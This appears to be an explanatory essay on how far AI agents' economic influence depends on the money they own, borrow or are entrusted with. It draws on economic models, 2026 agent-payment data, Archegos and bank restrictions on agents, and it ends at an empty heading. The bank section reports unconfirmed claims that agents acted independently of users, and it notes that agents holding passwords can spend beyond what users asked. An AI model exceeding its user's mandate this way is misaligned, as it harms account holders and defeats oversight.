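# How much economic influence AI agents can have relative to the resources they control

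## What an AI agent can own, direct and influence

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out multi-step tasks, including buying and selling, with little human direction at each step. Specialised programs have traded on stock exchanges for decades. General-purpose agents that shop, book travel and pay other programs for data are much newer, and most of the payment systems built for them date from 2025 and 2026. How much such an agent can change in an economy is an open question. A natural first answer is that it depends on how much money the agent can spend.

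*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) shows what the word "agent" now covers by quoting a test that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed in 2023, in which an AI system is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Such an agent can clearly buy $100,000 worth of goods. It is less clear whether it could also ruin a competitor worth fifty times as much, or move the price of something it never buys. The most it could change depends on whose money it is and on what counts as a change.

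### Whose money it is

An agent's *owned resources* are the money and assets to which the agent itself, or an entity that no human benefits from, has title or exclusive practical control. *Borrowed* resources must go back to a lender, usually with interest. *Entrusted resources* belong to someone else, who allows the agent to direct them. An agent's *command* is everything it can direct at a given moment, including credit that it could draw without asking anyone. Since a loan puts cash in the borrower's account and an equal debt beside it, the sum comes out right only if owned resources are net of debts:

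command = owned (net of debts) + borrowed + entrusted

Suppose the agent in the example owns its $100,000, borrows another $50,000 and manages a client's portfolio of $850,000. It controls $1 million but owns only a tenth of that. The difference matters most when the money grows. If every investment doubles, the agent keeps the gain on its own money and, after interest, the gain on the loan. The gain on the portfolio goes to the client, who can also end the arrangement at any time. An agent that manages only clients' money may direct large sums for years and earn nothing beyond its fees.

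Ownership usually combines legal title, a right that courts enforce, with practical control, the ability to move the asset. Present law does not give software legal title. A bank ties title to control by identifying the customer before it opens an account. A cryptocurrency wallet separates them because its funds are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, which accept any transfer validly signed with the wallet's secret key. Anyone can create a wallet and move funds without registration or identification (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*), and the transfers are irreversible. An agent with the only copy of the key therefore controls the funds, even though it has no legal title to them.

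It is hard for an agent to hold the only copy of a key, because whoever runs the server it works on can usually read its files, including the key. If the developer can empty a wallet at will, the money in it is only entrusted to the agent, whatever the ledger shows. Allen and colleagues describe trusted execution environments, isolated hardware modules that can conceal what a program does and holds. A key generated inside one could stay out of reach of the developer who launched the agent. Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether the developer has access to the key. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a blockchain standard for registering AI agents, with 386,665 identities on record. They note that one party may hold an agent's registered identity while a separate wallet makes its transactions.

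### Influence as a difference

*Economic influence* is the difference an agent makes to prices, output, or other people's choices and wealth. For any quantity X, it is X with the agent minus X without it. X without the agent is hard to estimate because other people would act differently in its absence. If the agent spends its $100,000 on office chairs for a company whose purchasing manager would otherwise have ordered the same chairs from the same shop, its influence on the chair market is zero, even though it spent the whole sum.

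One way to measure an agent's influence is by how much it moves prices. *Price impact* is the change in a price caused by a purchase or sale of a given size, and a $100,000 trade barely changes the price in a large market. According to Hadfield and Koh, when agents misjudge what their users want, prices stay informative if each buyer is small and if the errors are independent and average out to zero. Agents that share a bias towards certain marketplaces violate the second condition, and prices can then drift away from what people want even though each buyer is small.

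An agent's influence can also be measured by how much the economy produces that it would not have produced without the agent. If the agent spends the $100,000 on a machine that would otherwise have stood idle, output rises. Output does not change if the agent outbids a factory that would have used the machine equally well, though the seller is richer and the factory has to look elsewhere.

Those last changes belong to the third yardstick, the choices and wealth of other people, which often shows effects that the other two miss. For example, an agent that persuades a thousand people to switch to an equally good brand at the same price may determine which of two firms survives without changing prices or total output.

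### Three versions of the limit

The idea that money limits influence can mean at least three things:

- The *purchase claim*: an agent cannot buy more than it commands.
- The *effect claim*: an agent's total effect on the economy cannot exceed the value of what it commands. "Total effect" means the gains and losses of everyone else, in dollars, added up without letting losses cancel gains.
- The *share claim*: an agent's share of influence equals its share of resources. If it commands 1 percent of what all parties command, it accounts for 1 percent of the influence they exert.

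Almost by definition, an agent cannot spend more money than it commands. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (Reuters, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which reporters gave Muse, a personal agent from the technology company Meta, $200 to buy presents for five fictional relatives. Muse owned none of this money and had to ask for approval before each purchase. To stay within the total, it set a limit of $60 for a pair of athletic shoes. The money an agent commands limits its spending at any one moment, but not its total purchases over a year. An agent that buys $100,000 of stock every Monday and sells it at cost every Friday buys $5.2 million worth in a year and never commands more than $100,000.

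An agent that buys nothing can still affect prices, at least in theory. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model by Ichihashi and Smolin (2023) in which an AI system recommends products and people make every final purchase. The system slants its recommendations to lower the price a monopolist charges. A seller that loses recommendations when it charges more has a reason to charge less. If a million customers each pay a dollar less and buy as much as before, the customers are $1 million richer and the seller is $1 million poorer, though the agent's command could be zero throughout. No one has measured this effect in a real market. But the example is consistent with the purchase claim, so it is enough to show that the effect claim does not follow from the purchase claim.

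The share claim can fail even where the effect claim holds. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If two such assistants each have $100,000 to spend with the same suppliers, the better negotiator gets more goods. The assistants then have different effects on the suppliers' profits despite having equal resources, but neither needs to have shifted more than $100,000 of anyone's wealth.

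Another difficulty with the share claim is that agents' individual influences do not always sum to their combined influence. Suppose two agents with $100,000 each and two people with $60,000 each bid for one plot of land, and all four are willing to spend everything they have. The bidding stops at $100,000. Without one or both of the agents, it would stop at about $60,000. Each agent alone therefore makes a difference of about $40,000, and so does the pair together. Assigning each agent a "share" of influence requires a rule for dividing that $40,000, which the definition of influence does not supply.

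### What agents spent in 2026

At the end of 2026 agents transact mainly with other people's money. Developers load wallets with digital dollars for their agents to spend, according to Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). In a Salesforce survey covered in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Salesforce* (2026), 36 percent of people who use a personal agent had set up a separate credit card for it, and 9 percent gave it unlimited access to their financial details. The retailer Target treats whatever an agent buys as authorised by the shopper, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. By contrast, JPMorgan Chase forbids outside agents to log in with customers' credentials, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Nobody seems to have measured directly how much of the money agents spend is their own, so the judgement that most of it belongs to others rests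 on how the products work.

Researchers can best count the payments that run through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A program requests something that costs money from a website, such as a data feed. The site replies with a price, and the program signs a transfer of stablecoins (tokens that track the dollar). An intermediary called the facilitator submits the transfer to a public blockchain and pays the transaction fee. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 136.7 million such payments, worth $44.1 million in all, on Base, the main blockchain for x402, between September 2025 and June 2026.

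The researchers then traced the payments and found that, in 54 percent of them by value, a wallet had paid itself or the funds had circled inside a closed group of wallets. Another 64 percent of payments by number stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. These payments may be fake, or they may be ordinary transfers between a platform's internal accounts, because legitimate platforms also fund their users' agents from one treasury. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. Payments that they could not prove were manufactured came to $20.3 million, so independent demand lies somewhere between those two figures, which differ by a factor of about a hundred.

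Even this range doesn't show whether AI agents made the payments, because a scheduled script and an agent leave the same record (Hodge, 2026, *Who's Actually Paying?*). Hodge, who works at the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. A permissive test for agent-like behaviour kept 7.5 percent of that, about $1.9 million, and a strict test kept 0.6 percent, about $150,000. Both tests look for payers whose amounts vary, so an agent that repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price counts as a script, and the true figure may be higher. Hodge estimates that identifiable agents now spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month on x402. At that rate, the agent with $100,000 could pay for all their purchases for nine to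 twenty months.

Larger reported totals need careful interpretation. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) attributes nearly all of August's $2.6 billion to a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, and almost none of it to agents. In a more recent count, the data firm Allium found 68.3 million agent payments worth $3.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about five cents each, according to Coin Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Hodge's point about scripts applies to that count too.

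All of these figures leave out card purchases, which may well make up the larger part of agent spending. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports 197 times as many agent orders on its network in late November as in the previous year's peak season. Agent orders this season averaged $218, against $98 for direct purchases, but the report gives no total. The payments company Stripe has published growth rates for its agent wallet but no dollar amounts. Outsiders can hardly work out the totals themselves, because agent activity is hard to identify. Meta tells users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity" to the sites it visits, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers a report in which 97.7 percent of legitimate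 agent sessions carried no verified identity.

The share of online purchases made through AI agents is small. Coin Turk reports that the fraud-prevention company Accertify found agents placing orders at 55 percent of the retailers it examined over Black Friday, but making well under 1 percent of purchases. According to Inc. Russia, about 500 of the 320 million trips and orders at the ride and delivery company Uber in the last week of October came through agents. Salesforce forecast $357 billion of online sales worldwide for the week up to Cyber Monday. One percent of that would be $3.6 billion, and Uber's rate would give about $560,000. The actual value of agents' purchases that week could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

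Payment counts also leave out whatever an agent changes without paying. In KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, a Salesforce analyst says only about 8 percent of shoppers have let an agent buy for them, yet the company expected AI to influence $75.8 billion of sales in Black Friday week. The forecast appears to count the full value of every purchase in which an AI tool played some part. If a shopper asks a chatbot about a kettle she would have bought anyway, the total includes the kettle's price even though the chatbot had no influence in the sense used here. In the survey that Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος covers, 11 percent said they would drop a purchase if an AI assistant advised against it. That is closer to a comparison with what would happen without the agent, though it records only what people say they would do.

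## When a budget does limit an agent's effect

The best support for the idea that money limits influence comes from several standard economic models in which a trader with little money can have little effect. In one of them, a trader's weight in the market is exactly proportional to its wealth.

### Small traders and fixed prices

Economists call the purchase claim the *budget constraint*. In *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann, 1964), each trader starts with a bundle of goods and can trade it for any bundle that costs no more at market prices. An agent that starts with 1,000 shares priced at $100 each can trade them for $100,000 worth of anything on sale. The model has no lenders, so the agent cannot spend more than its shares are worth.

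The budget constraint is a fixed limit only if the agent can't change the prices used to calculate it. If the agent's orders could double the price of its shares, they would double its budget too. Economists therefore usually also assume that each trader is a *price-taker*, someone whose orders don't change prices.

A price-taking agent's budget limits its effect on others as well as its purchases. As long as prices stay the same, everyone else can afford exactly what they could have afforded without the agent, and the agent pays the full market price for whatever it buys. Its effect on others is therefore about zero, which easily satisfies the effect claim.

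It isn't obvious that any real trader is a price-taker because, as Aumann pointed out, each of a finite number of traders must have some influence on the market, however slight. He therefore modelled the traders as a continuum, like the points on a line. Total demand is then an integral over all traders, and changing one trader's demand changes the function only at a single point, which leaves the integral the same. He compared this to the way physicists treat a fluid as continuous although it consists of finitely many molecules.

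Aumann also proved that bargaining in such a market gets traders no better deals than market prices do. He considered the outcomes in which no group of traders could make all its members better off by leaving and trading only among themselves. These are exactly the outcomes of trading at market prices, where almost every trader ends up with goods worth as much as the goods it brought. If a whole class of skilled negotiators, such as the more capable AI assistants, won better deals in this market, the traders who lost out could leave and do better by trading with each other.

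Actual markets have finitely many traders, so it matters how fast their influence shrinks as the market grows. *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Postlewaite and Roberts, 1976) examines how much a consumer can gain by misstating its demand to shift prices. A consumer can usually gain something in a finite market, but the gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the economy grows by replication, which adds identical copies of every consumer and every good. The second is that equilibrium prices respond continuously in the limit, which excludes economies where a slight change in demand makes prices jump.

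Their theorem, though, applies more to what the consumer gains than to what others lose. A trader that wants profit will stop trying to move prices once that no longer pays. An agent instructed to hurt a competitor may accept a loss, and then only the small size of its orders limits its effect.

### The trading post

The trading post, a simple model market, shows how far a given sum of money can move a price. In Shapley's *Noncooperative General Exchange* (1974), buyers put money on each good, and the price is the total bid divided by the quantity on offer:

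price = total money bid ÷ quantity offered

Each buyer then receives units in proportion to its bid. Shapley and Shubik developed the model in *Trade Using One Commodity as a Means of Payment* (1977). According to *Proportional Dynamics in Exchange Economies* (2019), others have since rediscovered the rule several times, including as a way to share capacity in computer networks.

Suppose sellers offer 1,000 units of some good and other buyers bid $99,000 for them. An agent then joins with $1,000 of its own, or with $10,000 that it has borrowed:

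| Agent's bid | Price per unit | Units for the agent | Units for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $99 | 0 | 1,000 |
| $1,000 (owned) | $100 | 10 | 990 |
| $10,000 (borrowed) | $109 | about 92 | about 908 |

The share claim holds exactly in this market. With $1,000, the agent supplies 1 percent of the money and gets 1 percent of the goods, and if it left, the price would fall by 1 percent. Every dollar raises the price by a tenth of a cent no matter who else is bidding, so the buyers' contributions add up to the whole price, unlike in the auction for a plot of land.

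The claim about effect holds up slightly less well. When the agent bids $1,000, the sellers take in $1,000 more than they would have without it. The other buyers spend the same $99,000 as before but get ten fewer units, which are worth $1,000 at the new price. The gain and the loss add up to $2,000, twice the agent's budget. It seems fair to object that this sum counts the same transfer twice. But the total stays at twice the agent's bid however large the bid is, so the budget still limits how much good or harm the agent can do here.

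The same bid moves the price less in a bigger market. If a hundred such posts merged, the combined post would have 100,000 units and $9.9 million in other bids, and the agent's $1,000 would raise the price from $99 to $99.01. According to *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (2019), as the number of buyers at a trading post goes to infinity, the outcome of strategic bidding approaches the outcome with buyers who take the price as given.

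All of these figures assume that nobody reacts to the higher price. In practice, sellers might bring more units to market or other buyers might switch to a substitute, and either would pull the price back down. But if the other buyers can't do without the good, they may move money into it from elsewhere, and then the agent's $1,000 could raise the price by more than a dollar.

An agent's budget limits how much it can raise the total value of everything sold if every buyer spends its full budget, as in the version of the model in *Asynchronous Proportional Response Dynamics in Markets with Adversarial Scheduling* (2023). That total equals the sum of all budgets, so an agent with $1,000 adds exactly $1,000 to it, however the other buyers rearrange their bids. The agent can still change the price of one good relative to another by more than its budget would suggest.

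### Betting markets and wealth-weighted prices

Prices in some markets reflect opinions about the future, and in one model of these markets, too, money sets the weight of each opinion. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and nothing when it doesn't, a price of 50 cents corresponds to a 50 percent chance. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) assumes that every trader follows the Kelly rule, a formula for sizing bets so that wealth grows fastest in the long run.

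Take a trader with wealth w who puts the chance of the event at p when the market price is m. If p is above m, the rule is to stake the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of w on the event. If p is below m, the trader stakes (m − p)/m of its wealth against the event. In both cases, dividing the stake by the cost of a contract gives

contracts bought = w × (p − m) ÷ (m × (1 − m))

where a negative number stands for a bet against. Every bet needs someone on the other side, so the contracts of all traders must add up to zero. Since m × (1 − m) is the same for everyone, it drops out of the sum. With each trader's wealth written as a share of the total, what remains is

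m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose an agent holds 1 percent of the wealth in a market and believes an event has a 90 percent chance of happening, while everyone else believes the chance is 50 percent. The price is the wealth-weighted average of these beliefs, 0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × 50, or 50.4 percent. If the market's total wealth is $10 million, the agent has $100,000 and stakes about $79,800 of it. This moves the price by only 0.4 percentage points because the others need to stake less than 1 percent of their money to take the other side of the bet. If the agent staked all $100,000, the price would rise only to 50.5 percent.

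The agent's weight in the price thus equals its share of wealth, and it moves the price by that weight multiplied by how far it disagrees with the others. An agent that also believed 50 percent would have the same weight but would not move the price. An agent with 1 percent of the wealth can move the price by at most one percentage point, however much it disagrees.

A trader's weight in the market price is proportional to its wealth only if all traders stake the same fraction of the Kelly amount. Many practitioners stake less than the full amount because it makes their wealth swing too much. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that a trader's weight is then proportional to its wealth multiplied by the fraction it stakes. If the others stake a fifth of the Kelly amount and the agent stakes all of it, the agent has 1 percent of the wealth but 4.8 percent of the weight, and the price goes to 51.9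 percent. The weights would also change over repeated bets, since money moves from worse predictors to better ones.

In the basic version of the model, traders also don't change their beliefs in response to the price or to what other traders do. If they did, and suspected that the agent had inside information, a modest bet by the agent might change their beliefs, and their money would then move the price along with the agent's. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* addresses a related problem: when only a few producers hold private information, they can affect prices through what their behaviour in the market reveals, and a market whose prices reveal everything gives them a reason to misrepresent what they know. Replicating the economy shrinks what the literature calls their *informational size*. A trader with little money can therefore still have a large effect on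 prices through its information, which the wealth-weighted formula doesn't capture.

### Hulten's theorem

The trading post and the betting market only move existing goods and money between people. An agent that runs a firm, or advises one, can also change how much the economy produces. The standard result on this comes from Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*. Suppose a producer's productivity, the output it gets from given inputs, rises or falls slightly. In a competitive economy, total output then changes as follows:

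% change in total output = (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in its productivity

Suppose a firm has sales of $10 billion in an economy with a GDP of $1 trillion, so its sales equal 1 percent of GDP. If an agent reorganises the firm's warehouses and the firm's productivity rises by 2 percent, total output rises by 0.02 percent, or $200 million, which is 2 percent of the firm's sales.

The firm can now make 2 percent more with the same workers and materials, and the market price measures what the additional goods are worth to buyers. Workers and machines might then move between firms, but after a very small change this adds almost nothing, because in an efficient economy they were already where they were worth most. The firm's sales are therefore enough to estimate the effect of the improvement, regardless of who supplies the firm or buys from it.

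Total sales exceed GDP because GDP counts only final goods. Suppose a miller sells $60 of flour to a baker, who sells $100 of bread, and the economy makes nothing else. GDP is $100, but total sales are $160. If the miller and baker both become 1 percent more productive, output rises by about 1.6 percent, since the baker gets more flour and also makes more bread from each sack. So the producers' shares of influence, measured against GDP, add up to 160 percent. The share claim can hold only if "share" means a share of all sales.

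The effect claim has to account for the fact that sales are measured over a period, while command is a sum at one moment. In Hulten's setting, competition leaves no profits, so a firm's yearly costs equal its yearly sales, and a 2 percent improvement is worth 2 percent of what the firm spends that year. But a firm can spend the same money many times, like the agent that traded $5.2 million of stock a year with $100,000. If an agent runs a small trading company with that turnover, making the company 2 percent more productive adds about $104,000 to output over the year, slightly more than the agent ever commands at once. Defending the effect claim would therefore require comparing a year's effects with a year's spending.

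### Large shocks to things that are hard to replace

Hulten's formula is exact only for very small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares the retailer Walmart with the whole of electricity production, each of which has sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP. The paper's analysis supports the common-sense view that losing a large part of electricity production would do more damage than losing a similar part of Walmart, whereas the formula implies that the damage would be the same.

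The formula doesn't account for changes in the producer's share of sales during the shock. When a good is hard to replace, buyers bid its price up by a larger percentage than the quantity falls, so spending on it grows as a share of GDP and each further percent lost does more damage than the one before. If buyers can easily switch to substitutes, the good's share shrinks and each further loss does less damage.

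In Baqaee and Farhi's simplest case, goods are in fixed supply, workers cannot move between industries, and one good accounts for 4 percent of spending. If 90 percent of that good disappears, extending Hulten's formula to a loss this large gives a fall in total output of about 9 percent. The actual fall depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change. Output falls by about 5 percent at an elasticity of 2, where the good is easy to replace, and by about 26 percent at an elasticity of one half. As the elasticity approaches zero, the formula becomes useless because the economy cannot make anything without the missing good.

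During the oil crises of the 1970s, the price of crude rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974 and $31 after a second round of restrictions in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that supply fell 13 percent below its trend. Oil sales were 1.8 percent of world GDP before the crisis, so Hulten's formula gives a loss of 0.23 percent of world output. By 1979 the share had risen to 7.6 percent. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7 percent, raises the estimated loss to 0.61 percent.

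Baqaee and Farhi acknowledge that the 13 percent is debatable, but the ratio between the two estimates, about 2.6, does not depend on it. That ratio is small enough that, in this episode, sales before the shock gave the right order of magnitude for the damage, even for a good that nearly every industry used.

A single firm is usually easier to replace than a whole industry. Baqaee and Farhi note that substitution dominates between firms in the same sector. If an agent wrecks one of many similar retailers, shoppers go to the others, and the economy loses less than the formula implies. If an agent makes one of them far more productive, shoppers switch to it, and the economy gains more than the formula implies. Sales therefore overstate the harm an agent can do and understate the good when it runs an ordinary firm with plenty of competitors. They understate the harm if the agent can disrupt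 an entire industry that other industries can't do without.

### What the results assume

Between them, these results rest on four premises, and real agents can break each one:

- *No credit.* Aumann's traders can spend only what they bring. At the trading post, a loan of $10,000 gave the agent ten times the effect of its own $1,000. Dubey and Shapley (1977), in *Noncooperative Exchange With a Continuum of Traders*, modelled a large economy twice, once without loans and once with both borrowing and bankruptcy.
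- *Many traders who act separately.* Aumann's proof makes a single trader negligible but not a coalition that includes a real fraction of the market, and he said that the model does not fit a company like General Motors. A million copies of one agent with $1,000 each, all buying the same thing on the same morning, are in effect one trader with $1 billion.
- *Substitutable goods.* Hulten's formula works for large losses only if buyers can replace what is missing reasonably well. The trading-post figures likewise assume that other buyers don't pull in money from elsewhere because they need the good at any price.
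- *Effects that pass through prices.* In every one of these models an agent affects others only by buying, selling or producing at market prices. An agent that publishes a competitor's trade secrets, or talks a firm's customers into leaving, may spend almost nothing, and its budget then says very little about the damage.

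## Directing more money than one owns

According to the purchase claim, an agent can spend only the money it controls, which can be far more than it owns. Borrowing can multiply that amount several times, and a client's permission can raise it from nothing to billions. Lenders and clients have to agree first, so how much money an agent controls depends mostly on what would persuade them and how easily they could change their minds.

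### Leverage

Leverage means using borrowed money to hold a larger position than one's own capital could pay for. Lenders require borrowers to cover part of the position themselves. That part is the *margin*, and it sets the limit:

largest position = own capital ÷ margin required

With a margin of 25 percent, an agent that owns $100,000 can borrow $300,000 and hold $400,000 of stock. If the stock rises by 10 percent, the agent gains $40,000, or 40 percent of its own money. If the stock falls by 10 percent, the agent loses $40,000, and its remaining $60,000 is less than 17 percent of the $360,000 position. At a 25 percent margin, $60,000 supports only $240,000 of stock, so the agent has to add money or sell $120,000 of stock, which is more than the $100,000 it owned at the start.

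Archegos Capital Management, which invested the personal fortune of the trader Bill Hwang, collapsed in March 2021. According to a 2022 complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Archegos had about $1.5 billion of capital and $10 billion of positions in March 2020, and more than $36 billion of capital and $160 billion of positions a year later.

Archegos held most of these positions through *total return swaps*, contracts in which a bank pays the client whatever a share gains, and the client pays the bank whatever the share loses, plus a fee. The bank usually buys the share to protect itself. Archegos's swaps therefore led banks to buy shares, which pushed prices up and gave Archegos paper gains that it could use as margin for more swaps. Because Archegos's own orders were increasing its budget, the budget did little to limit its trading.

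When some of the shares fell, the banks demanded margin that Archegos did not have, then sold shares. According to the US Department of Justice, nearly a dozen companies together lost more than $100 billion of apparent market value within days. That is almost three times the capital Archegos had at its peak, but less than the value of the positions it directed. On that figure alone, the effect claim can hold only if it refers to the positions Archegos directed rather than the capital it owned.

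Archegos got so much credit partly by lying to its banks about its other holdings, and a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. But the banks were also competing for his business. Credit Suisse, which later lost about $5.5 billion on Archegos, agreed in 2019 to a margin of 7.5 percent on the firm's swaps, which let each dollar of capital support more than $13 of positions. The bank agreed after Archegos told it that a rival already offered that rate, according to the report that Credit Suisse commissioned from the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021).

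### Who would lend to an agent?

A lender wants a borrower it can sue or security it can sell. Nobody can sue a program, and an agent that defaults can abandon its wallet and open another. A bank would therefore lend to the person or company behind the agent and base the size of the loan on their credit.

Security is less of a problem. Aave, a lending program on public blockchains, lends to any wallet that deposits enough cryptocurrency, and other users can sell off the deposit if its value falls too far. It makes no difference to the program whether a person or an agent holds the key. Because each loan is smaller than the deposit behind it, this kind of lending may seem to rule out leverage. But the borrower can spend the loan on more of the same asset, deposit that too, and borrow again. If every dollar deposited supports a loan of 75 cents, an agent that repeats this many times ends up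 with

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4

dollars of the asset for each dollar it owns. That is the same $400,000 as with a 25 percent margin.

A program can even borrow without collateral for a few seconds. In a *flash loan*, the loan and its repayment form a single transaction, and the blockchain cancels the whole transaction if the repayment fails. In April 2022, The Verge reported that someone had borrowed close to $1 billion this way and bought a 67 percent voting stake in Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project. The borrower then voted to hand over the project's reserves, repaid the loan and kept about $80 million. Beanstalk lost $182 million. Nothing suggests that the borrower was an AI agent, but an agent could have the good plan and the small amount of capital that this required.

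### Mandates and passwords

Users usually entrust money to an agent with a *mandate*, an instruction about what it may buy and for how much. How well a mandate limits the agent depends on how it is enforced. If a user loads a card with $200, the agent cannot spend more than that, even if it misreads its instructions. A blockchain wallet can also block transfers above a set amount. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025), the user signs a digital statement of what the agent may buy, and the shop and the payment company can check the purchase against it.

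Many people give an agent their bank password. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), the agent then has the same permissions as the customer, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. If a user gives an agent the password to a $20,000 account so that it can pay a $60 bill, the agent has access to all $20,000. The bank cannot easily detect unauthorised spending because it may see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

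### Voting other people's shares

Managing other people's assets can bring power without any spending. Shares carry votes on directors, mergers and executive pay, and when people invest through a fund, the fund's manager usually casts those votes. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *The Specter of the Giant Three*, estimated that the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. Nearly all the money behind those votes belongs to their clients.

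AI systems have begun to take part in this voting. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, had stopped using outside advice on how to vote at US companies. It replaced the advisers with Proxy IQ, an in-house AI platform that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers.

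The $7 trillion overstates what the platform could sway, because the sum includes bonds, cash and foreign shares, none of which carries a vote at a US company. The managers also still make the final decision, so the platform's influence depends on how often they follow a recommendation they would not have reached themselves. If they approve nearly every recommendation, the platform in practice directs the votes of a very large shareholder without owning any shares.

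### Control through layers of ownership

Control can also exceed ownership when companies own other companies. Suppose a holding company's only asset is 51 percent of a firm worth $100 million, so the holding company is worth $51 million. A second holding company, whose only asset is 51 percent of the first, is worth about $26 million, and an investor can buy 51 percent of it for about $13.3 million. The investor can outvote everyone else at each level and so controls a $100 million firm with $13.3 million. An agent that managed the investor's shares could control the firm without owning any of them.

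Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The Network of Global Corporate Control*, traced chains of ownership among more than 43,000 transnational companies in a 2007 database. They measured each shareholder's control over the revenue of every company it held, directly or through other companies. By this measure, 737 shareholders had 80 percent of the control, and a core of 147 companies, most of them financial, had nearly 40 percent. The top shareholders had about ten times as much control as one would expect from their wealth alone.

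If control is a fair measure of influence, the share claim is wrong by a factor of ten for the largest shareholders. But the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam objected in *New Scientist* in 2011 that the analysis treats ownership as control, although many of the largest shareholders are fund managers who may not try to direct the companies they hold. *Hidden Power of the Big Three?* (Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo, 2017) found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street mostly voted with management. Vitali and colleagues also did not show that the 147 companies act together. Their figures are best read as the control these shareholders could exercise if they chose to.

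An AI system might use more of that control than people do. Fund managers leave votes unexamined partly because research takes time, and an AI system could cheaply study every item at every meeting. Whether it would then vote against company management more often depends on the fund manager's instructions.

### The October 2026 bank restrictions

Customers may want to entrust money to an agent, but a bank usually holds the money and can refuse to deal with the agent. Several large US banks refused in October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched Muse. The table lists their positions, as reported by National Law Review, PYMNTS (*Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*) and IBTimes UK (*US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*).

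| Bank | Position on outside agents | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents may not log in with a customer's credentials, move money or pay bills | Let agents read balances through approved connectors |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, 10 to 20 times a week | Use the bank's own assistant; read-only connections are in development |
| Citigroup | Third-party agents may not log in or transact | Share limited data through approved providers |
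| Bank of America | Agents may not move money; the chief executive wants a human to authorise every payment out | Let approved connectors read balances |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but it may restrict or block particular tools | Use agents at their own risk |
| Morgan Stanley | Unnamed sources report a block | Not stated |

The banks have confirmed most of this. A JPMorgan spokeswoman told CNBC that the bank does not let third parties log in with customers' credentials "because it is not safe", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Wells Fargo told customers in its own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), that requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

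The more alarming reports have weaker support. On 22 October the news site Axios, citing unnamed people at several banks, reported that some agents had telephoned call centres or seemed to act independently of their users. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents, but only Axios reported that agents seemed to act independently. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that no confirmed report shows a customer losing money this way. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms. A banking source told Reuters that agent activity isn't necessarily unauthorised if the customer shared the password willingly.

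Schwab's figures suggest that the banks blocked outside AI agents mainly as a precaution. Its 10 to 20 blocked attempts a week are tiny for a firm that holds $13.3 trillion of client assets (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). The banks also had a commercial reason. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to wherever it earns most (The Paypers, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*). Outside agents could do the same, but they could also move the money to another bank.

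Some banks have told customers that they are responsible for whatever an agent does with their login. Under JPMorgan's new terms, which take effect in January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Citigroup, PNC and Citizens made similar changes in November, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. An agent that gets past the block can therefore use the whole account in the customer's name, regardless of what the customer asked it to do.

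### One model in many accounts

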